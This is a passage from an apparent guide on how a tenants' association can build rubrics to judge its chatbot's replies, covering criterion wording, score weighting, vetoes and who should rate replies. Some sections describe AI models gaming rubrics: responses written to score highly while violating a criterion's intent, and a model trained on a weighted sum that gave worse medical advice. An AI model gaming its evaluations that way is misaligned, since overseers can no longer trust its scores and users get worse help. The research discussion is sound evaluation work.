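GPT-4o scored 78% to 88%, but on five of the six objects a judge that failed every picture would have done at least as well. The coauthor's scores are also high partly because few pictures were good. The cane is the most informative object because a fair number of its pictures passed, and there the coauthor did hardly better than a judge that failed everything.

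Some of the disagreement came from wording. One criterion said that the cane's body "must have sections that are a white color". The coauthor took the plural literally and looked for two white sections, while the workshop leader wanted at least one. Changing a few words would fix that. The criterion that the saree must not have "heavy embellishments" was harder to fix, and the two agreed on only 58% of pictures. The workshop leader remembered that participants liked a patterned gold border and objected to decoration elsewhere on the saree, a distinction that the criterion left out. The coauthor had not heard that conversation and failed pictures with any embellishment.

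GPT-4o's agreement with the workshop leader also varied widely between criteria, which the overall verdicts don't show. It matched the leader on 98% of pictures when checking whether a cane had white sections, but on 39% when checking whether the braille was arranged in valid cells. Agreement was above 80% on 44% of the 48 criteria and below 50% on 10%. GPT-4o was also more lenient than the leader, passing more pictures for five of the six objects.

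Because this study used pictures, its error rates are weak evidence about chatbots. GPT-4o struggled mainly with shapes, spatial arrangement and materials, which a judge of text doesn't have to assess. The wording problems do apply to text, and are probably worse there, because a rater can see whether a cane has a curved handle but has to decide what a sentence implies. Keeping members' reasons next to the criteria and checking a judge on each criterion separately also seem worth copying.

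### Rewriting the rent rule

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, a framework from Amazon for testing and repairing rubrics, check each criterion for five properties:

- It measures one behaviour.
- Its scoring conditions do not contradict each other.
- A judge can apply it from the prompt, the response and any other material supplied.
- The conditions for a high and a low score are concrete.
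- It is clear when the criterion applies.

The draft criterion for the rent rule was "If the response mentions withholding rent as an option, it states that the tenant could be evicted." It measures one behaviour and does not contradict itself, but is weaker on the other three properties.

The committee first has to define its terms. "Withholding rent" could mean paying nothing, paying less, or paying late on purpose, and the committee includes all three. It also decides that "some tenants hold back rent" presents withholding as an option, since a worried tenant would hear it that way. To state the risk, a reply has to say that the tenant could be evicted or lose the home. "Could put your tenancy at risk" isn't enough, because of the boiler winter.

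The rule does not apply to most replies, because they never mention withholding rent. A rater who can only choose "pass" or "fail" will pass them, so the committee adds a third verdict, "not applicable". Of the 200 replies, 19 now pass, 12 fail and 169 are not applicable, so the 169 cannot be mistaken for evidence of good warnings. Johnson and colleagues instead counted criteria that did not apply as met. Six of their ten criteria for the snake boat concern its crew, and a picture with no crew met all six by default.

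The committee agrees with the lawyer that paying rent into a protected account is not withholding it, so the rule needs an exception. But a rater cannot tell from the reply alone whether a scheme is genuine, so the instructions need a list of the schemes that count. The committee also excludes replies that advise against withholding rent, because they do not suggest it.

Examples of passing and failing replies can give new raters much of what the committee remembers but the rule's wording leaves out. Borderline examples are the most useful, because raters would already agree that "You could be evicted" passes and that a reply with no warning fails.

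Finally, the rater has to copy out the words behind each verdict. This slows rating down, but it makes a disagreement much easier to trace. If two raters quote the same sentence and reach different verdicts, the definition is unclear. If one of them quotes a sentence that the other overlooked, it was a slip. The finished criterion looks like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Applies when | The reply presents not paying rent, paying less than is due, or paying late on purpose as something the tenant could do. |
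| Not applicable when | The reply only advises against it, or means paying into a protected account on the attached list. |
| Passes when | The reply says that the tenant could be evicted or could lose the home. |
| Just passes | "Some landlords would go to court to get you out." |
| Just fails | "This could put your tenancy at risk." |
| Evidence | Copy the words that suggest withholding and the words that name the risk. |

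This is well under the 150 words that Roy and colleagues allow for a repaired criterion. They also ban examples tied to one topic, because they want criteria that work for many kinds of prompt. The association can ignore that ban because it has only one topic.

The reply about the broken heating now fails on eviction, even when the lawyer is the one reading it.

The advice-line rule is even easier to convert. Raters need a definition of "running" and the correct number, so that they can fail replies that give an out-of-date one. If a member writes that court papers came last week but gives no date, the committee would probably still want the reply to include the number. The criterion should therefore apply to any mention of court papers or a formal notice unless the deadline has clearly passed.

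Rules can also conflict. Suppose a member writes, "Should I just stop paying? Please don't go on about eviction, I've had it from everyone." A reply that leaves out eviction, as she asks, sounds neighbourly, but it breaks the rent rule if it suggests withholding rent. The committee might rank the rent rule higher and tell raters never to fail a reply as unneighbourly merely because it mentions eviction. A chatbot could also satisfy both rules by not suggesting that she withhold rent. A ranking is necessary only when no reply could satisfy both rules, which is probably rarer than it looks.

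### Agreement can hide a bad criterion

Even if the raters now agree on nearly every reply, the criterion could still be poor. Every rater would pass the reply "Some tenants hold back rent. In theory you could be evicted, but it hardly ever happens." The two members who lost their flats would be appalled by it.

Roy and colleagues tested for this kind of failure. For each criterion, one model wrote responses meant to score highly while violating the criterion's intent. A second model scored them, and a third, which did not see the scores, judged whether they violated the intent. The "verified fool rate" is the share of attempts that scored highly and were judged to violate the intent. They also measured agreement among three model judges using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

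High agreement doesn't guarantee that a criterion is hard to fool. Of six sets of criteria, the easiest to fool, at 52%, had the second-highest agreement, 0.56, and the hardest to fool, at 30%, had the lowest, 0.32. But the set with the highest agreement was fairly hard to fool, at 33%, so agreement and difficulty of fooling are not simply opposed.

Surprisingly, specific criteria tended to be easier to fool than vague ones. Roy and colleagues explain that a precise criterion gives the attacker a precise target. A model asked to "base claims on evidence" can add citations that don't support its claims. They recommend keeping the criterion specific and rewording it to close the loophole, for example by adding a clause on what not to reward or a note describing a known trick. Rewriting one set of twenty criteria this way cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell only slightly,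 from 0.531 to 0.519. For the rent rule, the extra clause could be "A reply that names the risk and then dismisses it fails."

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. When three people checked 42 of the responses, the majority confirmed only 16 of the 22 that the third model had called cheating. Roy and colleagues also built and tested the criteria with data on which of two answers people preferred. The rent rule is a hard policy constraint, and they say their method is not meant for those. An ordinary chatbot also isn't trying to fool anyone, but cheating becomes a real danger when a developer adjusts a chatbot until it passes.

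A rubric can also make a model judge agree with people less often. In a test by Roy and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 picked the answer that people preferred 67.8% of the time with no rubric, but 65.2% of the time with the twenty criteria as first written. After they replaced the criteria that did not point towards the preferred answer, it reached 68.6%, slightly higher than with no rubric.

### The rule about neighbours

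"Speak to members as neighbours" can't be turned into a yes-or-no question as the rent rule can. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no questions. The rent rule works as an atomic criterion because a reply either names the risk or doesn't. How neighbourly a reply is, however, is a matter of degree and depends on the whole reply.

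The committee might add two criteria to the one on legal terms, "The reply does not blame the tenant for the problem" and "The reply does not call the tenant a customer". Raters would agree on whether a reply meets these. But a cold, hurried reply could pass all three, and a warm one would fail if it said "possession order" without explaining it.

Members' reasons for their judgements may help turn a rule into a criterion. In the image study, participants' explanations were more general than the features they named, and became the headings. The committee could collect twenty pairs of replies, ask members which reply in each pair sounds more like a neighbour, and record their reasons. If members keep saying "it sounded as if it had dealt with our landlord before", that points to a criterion about knowing the estate, which the committee would probably have missed by thinking only about politeness.

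Prohibitions also tend to be easier to write than ideals. People who can't define a good neighbour may quickly agree that a good neighbour doesn't lecture someone with a broken boiler about budgeting. A reply that meets a few such criteria isn't necessarily neighbourly, but raters can use them to identify some replies that aren't.

For the rest, it is probably best to keep a holistic verdict from several members who have the reasons in front of them, and to publish how they split. "Seven of nine members thought this sounded like a neighbour" is less tidy than a pass, but it keeps more information. At first, members should also give this verdict themselves instead of handing it to a model. The neighbour rule is implicit and cultural, and *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) reports that model judges diverged systematically from human experts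 on criteria of that kind.

The same work gives two principles for a whole rubric. No two criteria should penalise the same error, and a response that satisfies all of them should be good. The tenants can follow the first, for example by making sure that a missing eviction warning doesn't also count as unneighbourly. Their rules won't meet the second, because they are meant to cover only what the association insists on, and a reply can follow all three and still get the law wrong. The committee should therefore report the result as compliance with its rules, not as a quality score.

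### Prompts decide what the test can find

Even a good criterion is uninformative if no reply triggers it. If all 200 test messages had asked how to book a repair, the chatbot would have had no recorded failures on withholding rent, but only because the subject never came up.

Roy and colleagues measured how often this happens by calculating the share of a rubric's criteria that applied to a typical prompt. In one published set of twenty criteria, 3% applied, or fewer than one criterion per prompt. In their own set of twenty, 11 or 12 applied. A high share isn't always good. Criteria in two of the sets applied more often to prompts from an unrelated collection than to prompts from their own, which suggests that they were generic.

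A community's rules are narrow by design, so the association needs prompts aimed at them. These are easy to write for the advice line. One member has court papers due on Friday, another's deadline passed last month, and a third has had a letter but doesn't say when it arrived. The tester controls whether the rule applies, because the deadline is in the member's message.

The rent rule is different because it applies only when the chatbot suggests withholding rent. A tester can write messages about broken boilers and angry tenants, but the chatbot may never make that suggestion. Suppose a second chatbot answers the same 200 messages, suggests withholding rent twice and leaves out the warning once. Its failure rate is 50%, against 39% for the first chatbot, even though the first left out the warning twelve times. The committee needs both the failure rate among replies that suggest withholding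 rent and the number of failures among all 200 replies.

Results from prompts aimed at a rule do not show what members encounter in everyday use. But relying on ordinary messages would require many of them. The rent rule applied to 31 of the association's 200 replies, so at that rate it would take about 645 ordinary messages to collect 100 such replies. A small group could use a modest sample of real messages to estimate how often problems arise and a set of aimed prompts to find out what goes wrong, and report the two separately.

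Prompts can cause the failures that a test records. For the Indian objects, Johnson and colleagues found that simple prompts produced unrelated pictures from one image generator, so for three of the five generators they used longer prompts written by another model. Their published example for the saree describes one "neatly folded" on a table, but one criterion is that the picture must clearly show the saree's pleats and drape, and only 24% of saree pictures met it. The example for the snake boat includes "intricate carvings", but one criterion is that the bow must be plain. The prompts probably caused some of these failures. In the tenants' case, a test message that ends "answer in one sentence" would have a similar effect, because it leaves the chatbot little room for a warning and a phone number. Members are well placed to notice this if they write the messages or at least read them.

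### What a list leaves out

A more basic objection is that splitting a judgement into separate criteria destroys it. A person who judges a reply in context considers everything together, including who is asking, what they are afraid of and what they already know. Combining separate verdicts on each criterion does not restore that judgement. Rida Qadri and colleagues have argued for "thick evaluations" of how AI represents culture, which keep judgement and context together.

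The image study gives the objection some support. The workshop leader's memory of the discussion supplied information that the written criteria lacked, and the rubric left out the participants' preference for braille keyboards. The participants also accepted more pictures than their own rubrics passed. They accepted eight of the sixteen saree pictures, while the rubric passed five, and four of the sixteen boat pictures, while the rubric passed one. Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted "needs improvement" as acceptable. Still, one would expect such a gap if participants could see that a picture was slightly wrong but good enough.

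Criteria should be written down because nobody can check or contest a standard that exists only in someone's head. If the committee reports that the chatbot "didn't feel right", its developer doesn't know what to fix, and a member who thought the chatbot was fine has no specific claim to dispute. GPT-4o wrongly required a red band on the cane, and people could see the mistake because the requirement was in writing. A judge who applied the same requirement without stating it would have kept failing good canes, and no one would have known why.

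This argument is strongest where someone could lose their home because of a mistake. In those cases, the committee should be able to point to the missing words, and the developer should know which words to add. The argument is much weaker for tone, because the written criteria capture so little of what members care about that contesting them achieves little. The rent and advice-line rules are therefore worth itemising in full, and the neighbour rule only in part.

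The association could also leave a space beside the criteria for raters to note replies that pass every item but still seem wrong, and to say why. If several raters write that the chatbot mentions eviction so bluntly that a frightened tenant would stop reading, the committee has a reason to reconsider the rent rule and can start from their comments.

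## How should the verdicts on many criteria be combined?

With a verdict on every criterion, the tenants' committee can say where its chatbot fails. Members will probably also ask how good it is overall, and to give a single score, the committee has to decide how much each criterion counts. The same reply can score 90% or zero depending on that decision.

OpenAI's CoVal, a dataset of criteria for chatbot answers on contested subjects, is a useful case because OpenAI published both people's ratings of the criteria and the formula that turns them into a score. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the roughly 1,000 people who gave the ratings lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. They were not a community, since they shared no place or practice and had no way to adopt a rule together.

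### How CoVal turns ratings into a score

In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), each participant saw up to 20 invented prompts, such as a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each one, they ranked four possible answers and then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that a good answer does what the criterion describes, a negative rating meant that a good answer avoids it, and the size of the rating showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these, so each has only its writer's rating.

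Language models then removed entries like "I like this", contradictions like "be neutral and take a position on one side", and anything unclear or off topic. That left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, or roughly 15 per prompt. The full version of CoVal keeps all of these criteria, even where they conflict. The core version keeps at most four per prompt.

In the full version, a criterion's weight depends on its average rating and on how many people rated it:

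weight = mean rating × (number of raters)^¼

An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest sum that an answer could reach. Suppose a prompt has three criteria:

| Criterion | Mean rating | Raters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| B | +10 | 1 (its author) | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| C | −5 | 16 | −5 × 2 = −10 |

The best possible answer meets A and B, avoids C, and scores 22 points. An answer that meets only A scores 12/22, or 55%. An answer that meets A but does C scores 2/22, or 9%.

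B's author alone supplies 10 of the 22 available points, nearly as many as the sixteen people who rated A. If twelve of those sixteen rated A at +10 and four rated it at −6, A's mean would be 6, while B's would stay at 10 because nobody else saw B. People also tend to write criteria for things they care about, so criteria rated only by their authors probably have high ratings.

The fourth root is a compromise between ignoring the number of raters and counting every rating in full. Other choices would change the result a good deal:

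| Mean rating multiplied by | Weight of A | Weight of B | Score for meeting A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Fourth root of the number of raters | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Square root of the number of raters | 24 | 10 | 71% |
| Number of raters | 96 | 10 | 91% |

None of these choices deals with an even split. If eight people rate a criterion at +10 and eight rate it at −10, its mean rating is zero, so it has no effect on the score even though all sixteen people felt strongly about it.

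Scores in the full version also depend on how many criteria a prompt has. Hitzig and colleagues point out that answers tend to score lower when there are more, and that a full score can require an overly long answer. For some prompts, no single answer could satisfy all the criteria. A chatbot's scores on different topics therefore can't be compared directly, though two chatbots that answer the same prompts face the same difficulty.

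The core version is simpler, because an answer's score is the share of criteria it meets. Participants' ratings affect which criteria get into the core, but all core criteria count equally.

### Does the score match what people prefer?

Hitzig and colleagues checked the scores in a second study with 982 raters, 685 of whom had taken part in the first, and 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, raters ranked three answers: the crowd's favourite from the first study, a rewrite of it that incorporated up to three of the criteria, and a rewrite meant only to be clearer and more helpful.

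When two answers had different CoVal scores, raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, with the full version putting 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd and the core version 76%. A crowd's ranking is easier to predict than individual preferences because individuals disagree. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, a score that ranks that answer higher matches the crowd's ordering of the pair but the preferences of only 60% of the people.

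The corresponding figures for the four original answers to each prompt were lower, at 61% and 58%, even though participants had written their criteria after seeing those answers. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers differ too much for a simple comparison. They also found that a large gap between two scores predicts people's preference much better than a small one, so people may not prefer a chatbot that scores only two points higher than another.

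The test probably inflates the scores a little, because one of the three answers was rewritten to meet the criteria. The result shows that people tend to like a good answer with those features added. It is weaker evidence about answers from two different chatbots, which can differ in many ways that the criteria don't cover.

Preference would also be the wrong check for some community rules. A frightened tenant may well prefer the reply that doesn't mention eviction, but the association wrote the rent rule partly for tenants like that.

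### What a shorter rubric leaves out

To produce the core version, language models rewrote every criterion so that meeting it was good, merged near-duplicates, and chose up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. People reviewed the results. About 95% of prompts had four criteria in the end. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the participants' dominant views.

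One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full rubric includes requests to stick to economics, to explain the Islamic context, and to assess the effects on gender equality. The core rubric keeps the gender equality request and drops the other two, so an answer that sticks to economics, as some participants wanted, loses a quarter of the marks.

In another prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The full rubric has one criterion for a clear moral objection and another for a neutral, non-judgemental tone, and both have positive average ratings. The core rubric includes neither, so an answer can score full marks whether or not it objects.

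A small group can lose its criterion even when nobody disagrees with it. Suppose 16 tenants, four of them deaf, rate five criteria, and the committee keeps the four with the highest means. Four of the criteria are about repairs. The 12 hearing tenants rate each of these at +8 and the deaf tenants rate each at +2, for a mean of 6.5. The fifth criterion is that the chatbot gives a text number as well as the advice line's phone number. The deaf tenants rate it at +10 and everyone else at 0, so its mean is 2.5 and the committee drops it.

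*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses another way to choose, called balanced justified representation, which requires each selected opinion to represent about the same number of participants. With 16 members and four places, each place would represent about four people, so the deaf members would get one. A weaker version doesn't guarantee this, because a couple of very popular opinions can satisfy it and leave the other places open to anything. The balanced version can still select several nearly identical opinions.

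Using a language model to condense the list adds a further risk. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested models on summaries of 1,000 opinions about tariffs and 1,000 about how AI changes life. Every model represented the opinions of people who saw themselves as a minority less well than other people's. Merging criteria differs somewhat from summarising opinions, but it could fail in the same way. For example, a model might merge "gives the advice line's number" and "gives the text number" into "gives the association's contact details", and a reply with only a phone number would then pass.

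The simplest protection is to keep every criterion, which is easy for a community with three rules or even twenty. A community with a much longer list could publish the criteria it left out, along with their ratings, as OpenAI did by releasing the full version alongside the core.

### Averages and vetoes

Suppose the association now has ten rules, each with one criterion. A reply meets nine of them and breaks the rule about eviction. On a plain average it scores 90%, the same as a reply whose only fault is calling the tenant a customer. If the eviction rule has a veto, breaking it fails the reply regardless of the other nine.

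Averaging the verdicts lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that the usual weighted sum assumes that criteria contribute independently to the final score. That is reasonable for criteria about tone and clarity, but explaining a legal term well doesn't make up for advice that leads someone to lose their flat.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that a weighted sum can reward worse medical advice. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase changed it. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. The researchers then trained a small model to maximise the weighted sum. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria it had trained on, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate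 criteria, written by doctors, that test whether an answer gets the decision right for the user. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers recovered almost none. Language models gave the verdicts on both sets of criteria. Unless a developer adjusts the chatbot to raise its score, the edited answers are the more relevant evidence for an audit, because they involved no training. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a chatbot could raise its CoVal score with long, checklist-style answers.

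*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 tasks from professional work, using a veto: each task has mandatory criteria, and a model that fails any of them scores zero. The best model passed them all on 27.9% of tasks. On tasks where models scored zero, they still met about half of the other criteria, so an average would have given them a respectable mark. In one example, a model drafts a performance plan that deals with an employee's listed shortcomings but misses that the employee is a protected whistleblower. The mandatory criteria describe the mistakes that experts expect rather than an ideal answer. A community can often describe such mistakes from experience, as the tenants can after their boiler winter.

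*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, points out that a veto hides what went wrong because it treats one mistake and twenty mistakes alike. It uses vetoes only for failures that spoil the whole answer, such as recommending lilies that are poisonous to cats. It also reports one score that gives partial credit and another that counts only answers with no mistakes.

Each added veto also increases the chance of rejecting a good reply by mistake. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good replies on each of three veto criteria, and the errors are independent, it rejects about 14% of good replies. With ten veto criteria, it rejects about 40%. A community should therefore use few vetoes, and only for criteria that judges can apply reliably. The rent rule, with its definitions and borderline examples, is a good candidate for a veto, but the rule about neighbours is a poor one.

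Unlike making a rule mandatory, giving it a very heavy weight does not guarantee that a reply that breaks it will fail. Suppose the eviction rule counts three times as much as each of the other nine, and the pass mark is 80%. A reply that breaks only that rule scores 9/12, or 75%, and fails. But if the association later adds ten easy rules, each with the ordinary weight, and the reply meets them all, it scores 19/22, or 86%, and passes with the same omission.

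A cap avoids this problem. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming tasks, combines a veto, a cap and a weighted sum:

- If the work fails a "gate", such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, it scores zero.
- If it passes every gate but fails a "blocker", it scores the weighted sum or a fixed cap, whichever is lower.
- Otherwise it scores the weighted sum.

If the tenants treated the eviction rule as a blocker with a cap of 50%, the reply that breaks only that rule would score 50%, and a reply that also broke six other rules would score 30%. The cap keeps replies with serious failures from scoring above 50%, but worse replies still score lower.

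### Who should set the weights and vetoes?

Small differences in weight may not matter much. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the verdicts on each criterion fixed and compared four ways of weighting and grouping them. Across two model judges, the resulting scores picked the preferred answer from a pair between 71.3% and 73.3% of the time. CoVal's full and core versions also performed almost equally well, despite using different formulas. The committee probably needn't debate at length whether the advice-line rule should count two points or three. But all four of Qian and colleagues' schemes were kinds of average, so the study didn't test vetoes, and accuracy across many pairs can stay the same even if a few dangerous replies score well.

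Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, are more worried about equal weights, because these give minor and overlapping criteria as much influence as essential ones. They show a language model pairs of criteria, ask which matters more in each, revise answers that contradict each other, and calculate weights from the results. The association's members could make these comparisons instead. Three rules make only three pairs, and members could divide the 45 pairs from ten rules among themselves. Having members compare the rules matters more than the calculation, since a model would have to guess how much the association cares about eviction.

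Another proposal is to weight verdicts by confidence. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects that under equal weights an uncertain verdict affects the score as much as a confident one. That is a fair complaint about a model judge, but giving uncertain verdicts less weight would also reduce the influence of rules that are hard to judge. The neighbour rule would probably lose the most influence, however much members value it. It seems better for members to decide how important each rule is, and for the audit to report separately how reliable the verdicts on it are.

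Researchers can also infer weights from people's overall judgements. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, had 24 trained annotators rate conversations with IT helpdesk chatbots on eight specific qualities and on overall satisfaction. They then trained a small network to predict each annotator's ratings from a language model's answers to the same questions. On a scale of 1 to 4, the network's typical error on overall satisfaction was below 0.5, about half that of the unadjusted model. This approach could show whether a community's members would disagree about which of two chatbots is better. But it needs many ratings, and each annotator in this study rated about 31 conversations on average. Also, as with norms inferred from upvotes, nobody has agreed to the inferred weights.

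In published tests, researchers usually decide what counts as a veto. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), for example, stipulates that a zero on any one criterion is a catastrophic failure that overrides a passing average. The association has a better claim than researchers to set vetoes for its own rules. Members could adopt each veto at a meeting, as they would a rule, and record the harm it is meant to prevent. A housing lawyer, for instance, could propose a veto for advice that would make a tenant miss a court date, and members could accept or reject it.

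Ratings are a poor way to choose vetoes because a single enthusiast can have so much influence and because a serious harm may affect only a few members. Most tenants will never need the text number, but a deaf member with court papers due on Friday can't use the phone number. A meeting that hears from her might adopt the veto even though the average rating is 2.5.

The committee should decide how to combine the verdicts before it sees any results. Otherwise it could, without quite meaning to, choose weights that favour the chatbot it already likes.

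### Reporting each rule separately

An overall score can be the same for chatbots that fail in quite different ways. Suppose the association tests its current chatbot and a rival on the same 200 messages, and each criterion happens to apply equally often to both:

| Criterion | Replies it applied to | Current chatbot passed | Rival passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the risk of eviction | 31 | 19 | 29 |
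| Gives the advice line's number | 40 | 34 | 24 |
| Explains legal terms | 120 | 114 | 114 |
| All verdicts | 191 | 167 (87%) | 167 (87%) |

Both chatbots pass 87% of their checks, but the current one leaves out the eviction warning twelve times and the rival leaves out the phone number sixteen times. From the first three rows, members can decide which failure is worse, and the developer of either chatbot can see what to fix.

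The opioid audit by Mittal and colleagues reported a compliance rate for each norm but no overall score. A plain average of its rates for the six written rules would be about 81%. Most of that comes from near-perfect rates for the rules against advertising, trading and breaching anonymity. A reader who saw only the average would not learn that 35% of replies gave prescriptive advice.

CoVal could not easily report results this way. Each of its 15,000 criteria belongs to a single prompt, so there is no fixed list of rules to tabulate, and a total is the natural way to compare models over 986 prompts. The association can count failures rule by rule because a community's rules apply to every message they are relevant to.

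Even in CoVal, readers can use the separate verdicts to test the total. In one prompt, a parent wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5's chat version met two of the four core criteria, and its thinking version met all four. Hitzig and colleagues suggest that someone who objects to the criterion about expressing unconditional love could remove it and see whether the ranking holds. It does, because the thinking version then meets three out of three and the chat version two. If the reader also removes the criterion that asks for at least three conversation starters and a short script, the two versions tie. A religious group might instead remove the criterion that the answer affirm same-sex relationships, which both versions met.

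A total is still useful to a committee that has to choose between eight chatbots, because members can't easily compare eight columns of twenty rates and may just pick out the row that interests them. If the association publishes a total, it should print the weights beside it and keep the table underneath. For following a single chatbot from month to month, though, the number of replies that broke a veto rule is probably more useful than any average. For the current chatbot that number is 12 out of 200, and the committee can read all 12.

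## Who should decide whether a response complies?

The committee can read the 12 replies that lack an eviction warning only because someone marked them as failures. That person could be a committee member, a housing lawyer, a paid stranger or the tenant who asked the question, and these people would probably not all mark the same replies. Almost anyone can check whether a reply contains the advice line's current number. But the lawyer knows best whether the advice is legally sound, the members know what sounds neighbourly to them, and only the tenant knows what she wanted to find out.

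The main candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | What they know | Whom they answer to | What they cost | How they can err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members | How members talk, and what has gone wrong before | One another | Their free time, or a fee | They may favour or resent the tool, and may miss technical mistakes |
| Moderators and committee members | The rules, the reasons for them and past cases | The members, if members can replace them | Time from people who are already busy | They may read their own views into the rules |
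| Community organisations | Patterns in many people's problems | Their boards, their funders and the people they serve | Staff time, which is often scarce | They may know little about people who never come for help |
| Paid workers from the same population | The language and everyday circumstances | Whoever hires them | A fee for each task or hour | They may not know the rules, or may hurry |
| Professional experts | Facts and risks that others overlook | Their profession | High fees | They may apply their profession's standards in place of the community's |
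| Researchers | The definitions and the design of the test | Employers, funders and journals | Little, for the community | They may see only what their own definitions cover |
| The person who asked | What they wanted and whether they got it | Nobody | A few minutes per answer | They may like a bad answer |

Much of this is common sense about people's incentives. Researchers have tested parts of it, including whether outsiders really do judge differently.

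### How outsiders judge

Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024), which collected over 65,000 judgements from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. In one task, people looked at a picture of a bag, car, cooking pot, dog, plate of food or storefront, and said which regions the object and its background could come from. Some pictures were real photographs and the rest came from two image generators. One person from each region judged each picture.

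People were more likely than outsiders to recognise real photographs from their own region as representative of it. For generated pictures the overall result was mixed, but outsiders were often readier to accept stereotypes, such as a simple cooking pot as typical of Southeast Asia or a plate of meat and potatoes as typical of Europe. They also accepted rural scenes with rudimentary buildings as typical of Africa when people living there did not. In a follow-up survey, a respondent in Europe said that African "houses were not developed", and one in Southeast Asia expected European places to look "classy or elegant".

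An outsider who judges the tenants' chatbot could make the same kind of mistake. A reply that calls the tenant "love" and offers to put the kettle on might fit a stranger's idea of a neighbour, while people on the estate find it patronising. This is a guess, because Hall and colleagues studied objects in pictures. Their regions are also so broad that someone in Lagos would count as an insider on Ethiopian cooking pots. People even disagreed about real photographs of cooking pots from their own region. Hall and colleagues recommend asking both insiders and outsiders, since a picture that only outsiders find typical is probably a stereotype.

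Strangers also struggle to judge how a conversation felt to the person in it. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, hired 124 crowdworkers to rate 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. About five workers rated each conversation on 18 qualities, such as accuracy and rapport, and had to imagine being the person looking for a film.

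Müller and colleagues measured the share of variation in ratings that came from the conversations themselves, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For a single worker's ratings, the share ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. Averaging five workers' ratings raised these figures to 0.41 and 0.69. Much of the disagreement arose because some workers were consistently stricter than others. Workers' general impressions also influenced their answers, so scores for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the recommender again rose and fell together.

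Rapport, the quality closest to neighbourliness, reached only 0.47 even with five raters, which Müller and colleagues class as poor. But they did not ask the original film-seekers or any other insiders, so members might be just as inconsistent about neighbourliness.

Comparisons with the asker's own view are rarer. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer for someone. A language model played the user, with a full description of what the user wanted, and rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5. Two human annotators saw the conversation and the result but not the full description, and each gave exactly the same rating as the simulated user about 37% of the time. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.37 for one annotator and 0.44 for the other. Some of that gap may come from the difference between a person and a model, but it fits the idea that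 onlookers miss something when they don't know the need behind a question.

Researchers sometimes try to teach outsiders a community's ways. *Who's Asking?* (2025) hired workers through Prolific to rate invented questions about opioid use. The workers lived in the United States, used Reddit and spoke mainly English. They saw sample posts from r/OpiatesRecovery, and only those who correctly answered four test questions set by two of the researchers could continue. This procedure selects people who can apply the researchers' reading of the forum, so a worker who had been through withdrawal and thought that reading was wrong might fail.

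### Members and their office-holders

Community members can also disagree about whether a response complies. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated chatbot answers for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5. The researchers examined the 50 answers with the widest disagreement, and each had received both a 1 and a 5. This sample included only the most disputed answers, so it doesn't show how common such splits are. But an association that asks one volunteer to judge its chatbot could get either extreme on a contested reply.

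Moderators and committee members have a stronger claim to decide than a random volunteer, because they already apply the rules to real cases and may remember why each rule exists. Their authority depends partly on how they got the job and whether members trust them. In *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), a small study of one forum, the founder said that moderators discussed removals and bans until they all agreed, but a member thought that the posts reflected the moderators' own beliefs. This is only one old case, but members would have the same reason to distrust moderators' verdicts on a chatbot.

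The tenants' committee has a further conflict of interest if it chose the chatbot. It would then have spent members' money on the tool while facing re-election, which gives it a reason to judge that a doubtful reply complies. The committee is still the right body to say what a rule means, but members who had no part in the purchase could judge the replies.

### Samiksha: organisations advise, speakers judge

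Samiksha, the Indian health test by Hamna and colleagues, divides the work among several of these candidates. CIP designed the community side, Microsoft Research India advised on method, and Karya, which provides paid digital work to people with few opportunities, recruited the workers. The project ran from June to August 2025.

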